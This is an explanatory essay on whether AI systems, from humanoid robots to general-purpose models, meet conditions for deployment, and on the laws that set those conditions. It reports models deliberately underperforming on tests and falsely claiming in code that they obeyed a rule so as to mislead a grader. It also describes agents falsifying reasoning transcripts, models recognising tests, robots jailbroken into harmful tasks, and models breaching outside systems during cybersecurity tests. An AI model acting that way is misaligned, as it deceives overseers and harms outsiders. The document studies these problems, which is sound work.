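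Engineers can meet many of these requirements without understanding the learned software, by adding a separate stop like the warehouse robot's. But this assumes that stopping is safe. A factory arm's emergency stop cuts the power, either immediately or after a brief controlled stop, and brakes hold the joints. A humanoid needs its motors to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. If a 60 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from nearly 10 metres. Keeping the motors on avoids the fall, but then the stop depends on the balance software, which may be the part that has failed.

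Designers can make the robot kneel before it loses power, though that also takes time and working software. Employers can keep people out of the area where it could fall, but that removes much of the reason for building a robot that can work among people. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Household robots come under ISO 13482, which dates from 2014, before companies were selling humanoids for the home.

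### Robots that follow instructions

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. OpenVLA, a well-known example from 2024, has seven billion parameters, about 500,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Nobody can use the exact methods described above to verify a network that large, so the evidence comes from experiments.

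*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on simulated household tasks, varying seven things, including the camera angle, the lighting, the layout of objects and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Changing the instruction made little difference because the models largely ignored it. In *LIBERO-PRO*, a related test from the same year, models kept reaching for an object after the researchers had replaced it with something irrelevant.

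These were simulations, and the developers had tuned the models on a narrow set of tasks, so a commercial robot trained on more varied data may do better. But the 95% score would have looked like good evidence to a buyer, and the models couldn't maintain it when the camera was moved. EASA's second step, in which the company looks for gaps in its coverage of the operating domain, is designed to find this kind of weakness.

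A robot can also carry out a harmful instruction competently. In 2024 Robey, Pappas and colleagues attacked three systems controlled by language models: a driving simulator, a wheeled research robot and a commercial robot dog. Their program used one language model to write deceptive prompts, a second to judge the replies, and a third to check that the robot could execute the resulting commands. It then revised the prompts and tried again. It often achieved a 100% success rate on tasks such as delivering a bomb or blocking an emergency exit.

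Language models can approve harmful robot tasks without being deceived. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues asked several models whether a robot should carry out various tasks, and every model failed at least some of the tests. Some approved of taking away a person's wheelchair or cane. The models only judged written descriptions, and developers have since replaced them, so the results don't give a failure rate for current robots. But ISO 10218 was not designed for this kind of danger. A robot can stay within a force limit that prevents it from crushing someone's hand and still take away their cane.

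### What makers of home robots disclose

In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. It told buyers that Neo weighs about 30 kg, has soft coverings and won't handle very hot, heavy or sharp objects. If Neo can't do a chore, an employee can operate it remotely through its cameras at a time the owner has approved. The disclosure is useful, especially about privacy, but it covers only design features and restrictions and omits how often the robot falls or drops things. Remote operation isn't a complete safeguard either, because operators can make mistakes, as a Waymo remote assistant did when they misread a school bus.

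Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure, another humanoid maker, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a person's skull. Figure denies this and says it dismissed him for poor performance. A company that installs a factory robot to work in contact with people is expected to measure the forces involved, and a family buying a humanoid has at least as much reason to want those measurements.

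American law requires makers of consumer products to report dangerous defects once they learn of them, but it doesn't generally require approval before sale. Some useful evidence would be fairly easy to collect. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without a harmful fall would support a claim that such falls happen less than once in 10,000 hours. A maker could collect those hours in about five weeks with 100 robots working eight hours a day, preferably in 100 different homes with trained staff watching.

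## Do general-purpose models meet the requirement?

General-purpose models have no failure as obvious to count as a home robot's harmful falls. People use the same model to write software, ask about symptoms and run errands online, and a failure in one use may look nothing like a failure in another. The leading developers still test their models heavily before release and publish many of the results, but in most cases they decide for themselves whether the results are good enough.

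### What a developer does before release

Anthropic's process has five main parts:

1. Capability tests measure what the model can do. They include science exams, real programming problems and dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. Behaviour tests put the model in invented situations. In one, it learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and testers see whether it blackmails him.
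3. An alignment audit looks for unwanted tendencies that nobody had thought to test for. Much of the searching is automated, and researchers investigate the oddities it turns up.
4. A system card, a long document published with the model, reports the results.
5. The company's leaders decide whether to release the model under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing severe risks.

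An audit can find faults that ordinary scoring would miss. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model's answer of 491 would pass an accuracy test, but the model didn't mention the tool's different result, even though its instructions told it to report results accurately.

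Many developers now have a framework like Anthropic's policy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from February 2026. According to the AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its main parts are a risk report every three to six months, a public roadmap of safety work, and points at which senior executives, the board and a trust that helps choose the board can veto big advances in capability. Thezvi regards the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments because Anthropic can change it at any time.

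### Why nobody can put a number on the risk

Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them asked one question, a dangerous answer that came up once in a million questions would come up about 700 times a week. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test three million questions without getting a dangerous answer to rule out that rate. A developer could run that many, but someone would have to judge the answers, and the questions would have to resemble what people ask in practice.

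Models have also become harder to test reliably before release, because they now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister who wrote one of the report's forewords, calls the world's risk management frameworks immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and large gaps in the evidence.

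In 2025, several companies' tests couldn't rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The drug rule and the app rule differ on inconclusive results like these. The companies released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. That is more cautious than the app rule, but the argument for safety now depends on how well the safeguards work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised much like a safety case. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, supports some of them with narrower claims, and lists its own limitations. It gives the company's confidence in words:

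| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Do the models have strong capabilities that they hide? | Unlikely |
| Are they severely misaligned in most situations without anyone knowing? | Very unlikely |
| If so, would the company's precautions mitigate a catastrophe? | Somewhat likely |
| Would they do so if the misalignment were known, or appeared only in certain situations? | Likely |

Readers can assign very different probabilities to these words. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, which gives a 0.3% chance that the models are severely misaligned and the precautions fail. Another might choose 5% and 55%, which gives more than 2%, a large difference when the outcome is a catastrophe.

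The "very unlikely" in the second row rests on four weaker claims. Experience with earlier models and the results of the alignment assessment each make severe hidden misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Combining weak evidence like this is reasonable if the pieces are independent. If each piece cut the odds of misalignment to a fifth, four independent pieces would cut them to 1/625 of what they were. But experience with earlier models and the current assessment probably both rely on tests, so a model that recognises tests could undermine both. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

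*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report but agrees that the risk is low. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, the model family being assessed. This review may find mistakes, but it can't count as an independent check. It also adds to Barrett and colleagues' worry that decision-makers may not understand safety documents that AI helped to write.

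One proposal is for each decision-maker to write a personal statement of what they do and don't understand, which others can then test. An assessor might ask the decision-maker to predict how the system would respond to some change, or to say what evidence would overturn the argument. Barrett and colleagues have devised such tests but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

Companies that build on a general-purpose model may also be unable to show that the model is safe for their use. Barrett and colleagues imagine a robot maker that wants an AI agent to write the code for robots that work alongside people. To argue that its robots are safe, the company has to argue that the agent won't secretly sabotage the code, but it is in no position to investigate whether that's true. It could base its argument on a safety case for the model if the developer supplied one. Google DeepMind has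 published an argument that might serve this purpose, but Barrett and colleagues say that developers don't currently provide such cases to their customers.

### Written reasoning is getting harder to monitor

Reading a model's written reasoning is a cheap check, and although the reasoning is often incomplete, it can still reveal a plan to cheat.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, in which one model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong ones. When the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the reasoning, the model took covert actions more often. But some of the reasoning was hard to interpret because it was full of words like "marinade" and "watchers" whose meaning nobody could determine.

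This kind of monitoring is one of the easiest safety checks to run, but it can only catch what a model writes down, so it is less useful on the newest models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

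### Translating a model's internal activity into words

Anthropic's researchers therefore want to read the activity inside the network. At each word a language model processes, each layer of the network holds a long list of numbers, called an activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of English. It has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

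1. The activation verbalizer takes one activation and writes a description of it.
2. The activation reconstructor gets only the description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers.

Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt list *r* as close as possible to the original *h*, which means minimising the average of

error = (*h*₁ − *r*₁)² + (*h*₂ − *r*₂)² + …

Researchers then compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

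score = 1 − error / error from guessing the average

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a description that carries no information scores about 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carried much, but not all, of the information in the activations.

The process is like describing a photograph over the phone to someone who has to draw it. If the drawing is good, the description probably was too. But the training doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing truthful or even readable descriptions, and the two modules could in principle develop a code that only they understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

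The verbalizer first learned its style from summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would attend to in a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

#### Tests that the model recognised without saying so

Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle. In one transcript it gave ethical reasons for not doing so and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the NLA's descriptions of its activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

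Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by taking 50 random points in each of the model's responses. They counted a response as test-aware if the description of any of those points referred to a test. On ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were test-aware. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

The researchers chose 5% because the method flagged two of 50 transcripts from real programming work, or 4%. But two in 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so some of the ten results could be noise. Other experiments support the method better. The measured awareness rose when the researchers pushed the model's internal activity towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed it the other way. It also fell or stayed level on all 11 evaluations they rewrote to sound more like real requests. So the method seems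 to track something real, but its percentages don't measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

In a more worrying example from training, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a task and told it not to use macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. It didn't write why it added the line, but in the NLA's descriptions, the line was a way to mislead the grader.

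#### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help auditors find a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately corrupted. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things that automated graders supposedly reward, such as putting chocolate in recipes and not advising people to see a doctor. Researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these and to hide this.

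An AI agent had to investigate the model and find the root cause, which was that the model knew it was exploiting graders' errors. According to The Decoder, an agent with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% of runs. Agents that could only talk to the model, or that used sparse autoencoders, almost never succeeded.

An auditor can repeat the investigation, and if runs were independent, ten of them would have about a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88^10). But about nine of the ten reports would give another cause or none, and somebody would have to work out which to believe. The agent also had the information that something was wrong with the model, which nobody has before a real release. The result also depended on which layer of the network the researchers read. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about particular habits, such as the chocolate, but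 not about the motive behind them.

When agents could search the text the model was first trained on, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. So NLAs may be most useful to outside auditors who can examine a model's activity but not its training data.

#### Invented details

NLA descriptions are also sometimes false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a text about Korean historical records, its description referred to a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. The Decoder reports that descriptions of general themes were right about 64% of the time, but specific details such as quotations or numbers only 24% of the time. Researchers can check claims about a text by reading it, but for claims about how the model interpreted the situation they have to use indirect signs, such as whether the claim recurs at several neighbouring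 words.

Anthropic's researchers treat the NLA's descriptions as leads to check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided, on weak evidence, that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some of the training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They looked for such data and found it, so they no longer had to trust the NLA.

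A lead of this kind can justify holding a model back while researchers investigate, but the audits failed so often that finding no lead is a poor reason to release it. The computation required also limits how much the NLA can examine. It generates about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each token it examines, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, and many real tasks have longer transcripts.

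### The 2027 goal and the Goodfire result

In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. On December 3, 2026, the company's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed. The team had long aimed mainly to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and tracing the causes of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

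The change is compatible with Amodei's goal. A smoke alarm can detect fires without a theory of combustion, and the team may likewise get closer to reliable detection by working on it directly. Monitors that read internal activity already run on Anthropic's deployed models, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That leaves little time to meet the 2027 goal.

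Goodfire, an interpretability company, had given a much more hopeful account in October. It rejected the usual view that networks pack unrelated concepts into each neuron. Researchers had tried to separate these concepts with sparse autoencoders, but the results were disappointing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams mapping the same model got different results, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or even to unrelated text.

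In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this detour was largely unnecessary. Cammarata helped propose the packing theory but now thinks the field misread its main examples. The best known was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a shape they share. Other neurons start with one idea and come to respond to related ones. For example, a neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

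In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Goodfire counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. It estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the comparison with 1.7% is misleading because the two projects measured different things. Thezvi calls the work solid and important but partly overstated, and reports that interpretability researchers were generally less excited than other people in the industry. Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on how much weak activity is counted and what qualifies as "one thing". Someone who already expects a single theme can often find one. A fairer test is whether a second person can predict when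 the neuron will respond from the label alone. Goodfire says its automated explanations help with such predictions.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the result holds for their unpublished designs, though some of it probably does. Cammarata reports similar findings in Kimi K3, an open model with trillions of parameters, which is some reason for optimism.

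Even if the 90% figure is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is far from enough to predict what a model will do. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, so the unexplained 2–4% is still tens of thousands. Cammarata expects each explanation to make the next one easier, and thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than looking for "deception" in an unmapped one. If that is true, developers could offer much better evidence from understanding than they can now. So far, nobody has used such a map to clear a model for release.

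### When models left their tests

In the summer of 2026, models from several developers entered outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three such incidents. Its models had reached the internet because a contractor's test environment was misconfigured. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's tests.

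In both cases, testers had turned off the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, so ordinary customers weren't using the same version. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, or explaining away evidence that doesn't suit the task, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. The company had described both problems in earlier system cards.

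According to thezvi, Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best explained by the faulty setup and weren't evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from this milder account. The British case makes that account hard to defend, because the testers there had given the model internet access on purpose.

OpenAI had its own incident in July, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI is estimating how well its own product would have worked.

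METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had looked into how to falsify these transcripts, because they expected a grader to read them, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. It couldn't rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. Henry notes that the investigators couldn't run the model again afterwards, and that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any attempt to read the model's internal activity, which Henry attributes partly to immature tools.

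A rule that applies only at release would not have covered these incidents. The models harmed outsiders while developers were testing them, and OpenAI hadn't intended to release the main model in its incident. A condition that protects the public would have to cover testing and internal use too. Anthropic's risk report partly reflects this. It describes a review before internal deployment, and it rates catastrophic harm from customers' use of the company's models as unlikely compared with harm from the company's own use.

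### Holding a developer to its own rules

Outside assessments suggest that developers differ considerably. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded eight companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of highly capable AI. These grades are a year old and depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company can raise its grade by disclosing more without making its models safer.

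Two months later Anthropic, one of the two companies with the top grade, dropped the most demanding condition it had placed on its own deployments. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it to slowing down or stopping if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with separate accounts of what the company will do alone and what it thinks every developer should have to do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

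Anthropic's argument that stopping would leave AI development to less careful rivals has some force, much like the argument that delaying self-driving cars leaves dangerous human drivers on the road. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, none will stop. Thezvi adds that if the industry-wide rules describe what it takes to be safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports a rule that binds all developers more than it supports having no rule.

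Anthropic can still choose to delay training a model. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that it had postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety work and that no incident prompted the decision. Six weeks is a real disadvantage when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic set the standard, judged whether it had met it, and could have decided not to wait.

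Pressure on this arrangement is growing. According to thezvi in *AI #193*, Anthropic has told investors that it may imminently meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The August risk report lists a change to the policy's threshold for automated AI research among recent revisions. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis quotes Evan Hubinger, a team lead at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That is one researcher's judgement about systems nobody has released, so it is weak evidence about how safe today's Claude is. Amodei now wants a law that would let regulators block both releases and internal use.

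## What does the law require across fields, and who checks?

The law Amodei wants would cover only the most powerful models. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies one set of duties to many fields. It binds providers anywhere in the world that supply the EU market, according to the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). But the duties for high-risk systems, which are its main conditions of deployment, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

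### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or helping to decide immigration cases. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or a safety component of one, if the product's rules require an outside check. Cars and aircraft stay under their own rules, which are supposed to include similar requirements eventually. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery, including factory robots, into the same group as cars and aircraft.

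| Duty | What it involves | Interpretability required |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find foreseeable risks, including from misuse, reduce them, and test against limits set in advance | None |
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases | None |
| Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12) | Describe the design and test results, and record events automatically | A little: the system's general logic and main design choices |
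| Transparency to deployers (Article 13) | Let deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately | Some |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a person understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Some |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare the accuracy | None |
| Explanation to the person affected (Article 86) | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Some |

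The first six duties fall mainly on the provider, and the last on the deployer.

None of these articles requires an interpretable model. Article 13 comes closest, but it concerns interpreting outputs, which is much easier than understanding how a model produced them. If a doctor learns from a sepsis alarm's instructions that 13% of patients with an alert have sepsis, she can interpret the alert without knowing how the system calculated it. The provider must also supply information that helps to explain outputs, but only "where applicable", and a provider whose system offers no explanations could argue that the requirement doesn't apply.

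Article 14 says that the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to interpret the output correctly with the tools available. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps did little to stop doctors from following a biased model, so a provider could supply such tools without making oversight effective. Giving overseers some deliberately wrong outputs and counting how many they caught would better show whether oversight works, but the article doesn't expressly require this.

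The duty on data could do more than the transparency duties to prevent an error like the asthma rule, because it requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A provider that wrote "these records show how dangerous pneumonia is without treatment" would have a chance to notice that this is false.

The Act sets no number for how safe a system must be. It requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and the accuracy "appropriate", and the provider makes the first judgement of both. Technical standards are supposed to make these terms more precise.

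The GDPR's right to an explanation is limited to solely automated decisions. Article 86 also applies when an official makes the final decision based on a high-risk system's output, as Dutch officials did with childcare benefits. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not necessarily how the model weighed each fact. An office could truthfully cite a high score and a missing receipt without revealing that citizenship had raised the score.

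### The delay and the exemption for older systems

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries' slowness in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. This is a reasonable ground for some delay, because a company that has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy needs to know how its accuracy will be judged. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

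The postponement covers only the chapter sections on classification and on the duties of providers and deployers. It doesn't cover Article 86, which comes later in the Act. But Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

The delay matters more because the Act exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, not just individual copies. Suppose one company sells the first copy of a hiring program on December 1, 2027, and another company launches a competing program two days later. The first company could still sell new copies of the same design in 2035 without meeting any of the high-risk duties, while the second would have to meet them all from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

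Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes critics of this arrangement. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls it a loophole and an incentive to launch the riskiest systems early, because those have the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warns that hiring software could stay exempt from it indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, expects that a large share of the high-risk systems launched before the deadline will never have to comply.

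The size of the loophole depends on what counts as a significant change. If retraining a model on new data counts, most commercial products will probably come under the Act within a few years; otherwise, a provider could keep a product outside it for much longer. The exemption may also discourage repairs, because a provider that finds a bias in 2029 might avoid redesigning the system if the new design would have to meet every duty. The critics' case is strongest for hiring and credit, where an old model can stay in use for years, although the GDPR and discrimination law still apply to exempt systems.

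Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and postponed this problem without fixing it. The EU says compliance was more burdensome than expected because standards and authorities were not in place on time. If companies still struggle after the standards are published, the duties themselves are probably too heavy, but if compliance becomes routine, the delay will have dealt with the main problem.

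### South Korea went ahead

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring, loans and energy, and requires operators to manage risks, protect users, keep people in charge and document what they do.

They must also have a plan for explaining the system's results and the main criteria behind them, and for giving an overview of the training data. This requires interpretability more directly than Article 13 of the EU's Act does, but only as far as is technically feasible. An operator that chooses a very opaque model may therefore have to explain less than one that chooses a readable model. Rudin's proposed law would avoid this by requiring the operator to look first for a readable model that works equally well.

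The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

### The US government's rule for its own AI

American federal agencies have a strong condition of deployment for their own AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them for the White House, gave them a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, requires agencies to:

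- test the system before deployment
- assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop it
- monitor it in use
- train the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer people a human review and an appeal where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public

The memo lets an agency use a model without access to its code or data, and the agency can test such a model by sending it questions and looking at the answers. Staff have to be able to interpret the output, as under the EU's Act, but nobody has to explain how the model reached it. The memo excludes national security systems and exempts small pilots that meet certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement, with a written justification, if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical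 work. The memo creates no rights for the public.

Compliance was uneven when the deadline passed on April 3, 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done. Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review wasn't finished. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its remaining high-impact uses.

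Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no updates and did not reply. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing them. A mistaken match could do far more harm than an error in most of the uses other agencies had documented.

The agencies that must comply with the rule also decide whether it applies to their systems, and some have removed systems from its scope by reclassifying them as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may have been sensible corrections.

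The definition of high-impact AI leaves agencies a lot of discretion. AI qualifies only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, and 12% counted as high-impact. Government Executive (2026) reports 445 high-impact uses, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. Agencies excluded another 110 uses in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, often because the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's policy, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all, which is easier to determine.

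How AI used in hiring is classified depends on the wording of the rules. In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) said that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The EU lists recruitment as high-risk, and under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement in the decision doesn't by itself change that.

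The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses before the deadline. Its inspector general later said the agency needed better classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Human oversight also needs staff, and *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an Agriculture Department IT official considers such oversight unsustainable after the department's cuts.

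### General-purpose models

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes it as the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

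- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments and says how far outsiders were involved
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by following that framework. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer's voluntary promises are therefore enforceable only while they remain in its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

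Older laws may turn out to have more force. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The suit covers testing inside the company, but the state brought it after the harm and still has to prove its claims.

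The EU has regulated general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must document each model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

The EU's code of practice, published in 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance what risks they will accept, to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model before releasing it, and usually to involve independent evaluators. Most of the leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. The European Parliament and Council also note that the code has limited legal effect, and following it doesn't create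 a presumption of compliance with the Act.

Neither SB 53 nor the code makes interpretability a condition of release. A developer can evaluate a model entirely from its behaviour.

The June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme under which the US government gets early access to new models and checks them for cybersecurity risks. Semafor reports that the White House discussed the assessment framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details. The scheme builds on earlier arrangements. In 2024, for example, OpenAI offered the government's AI Safety Institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

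Critics object that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods. The columnist answers that the scheme is really meant to give the government early notice of what models can do, which may be useful for both attack and defence. That is a good reason to keep particular tests secret. But secrecy also makes the scheme of little use to anyone else as a safety check, because a hospital or bank can't learn what a model had to do to pass, or whether it passed.

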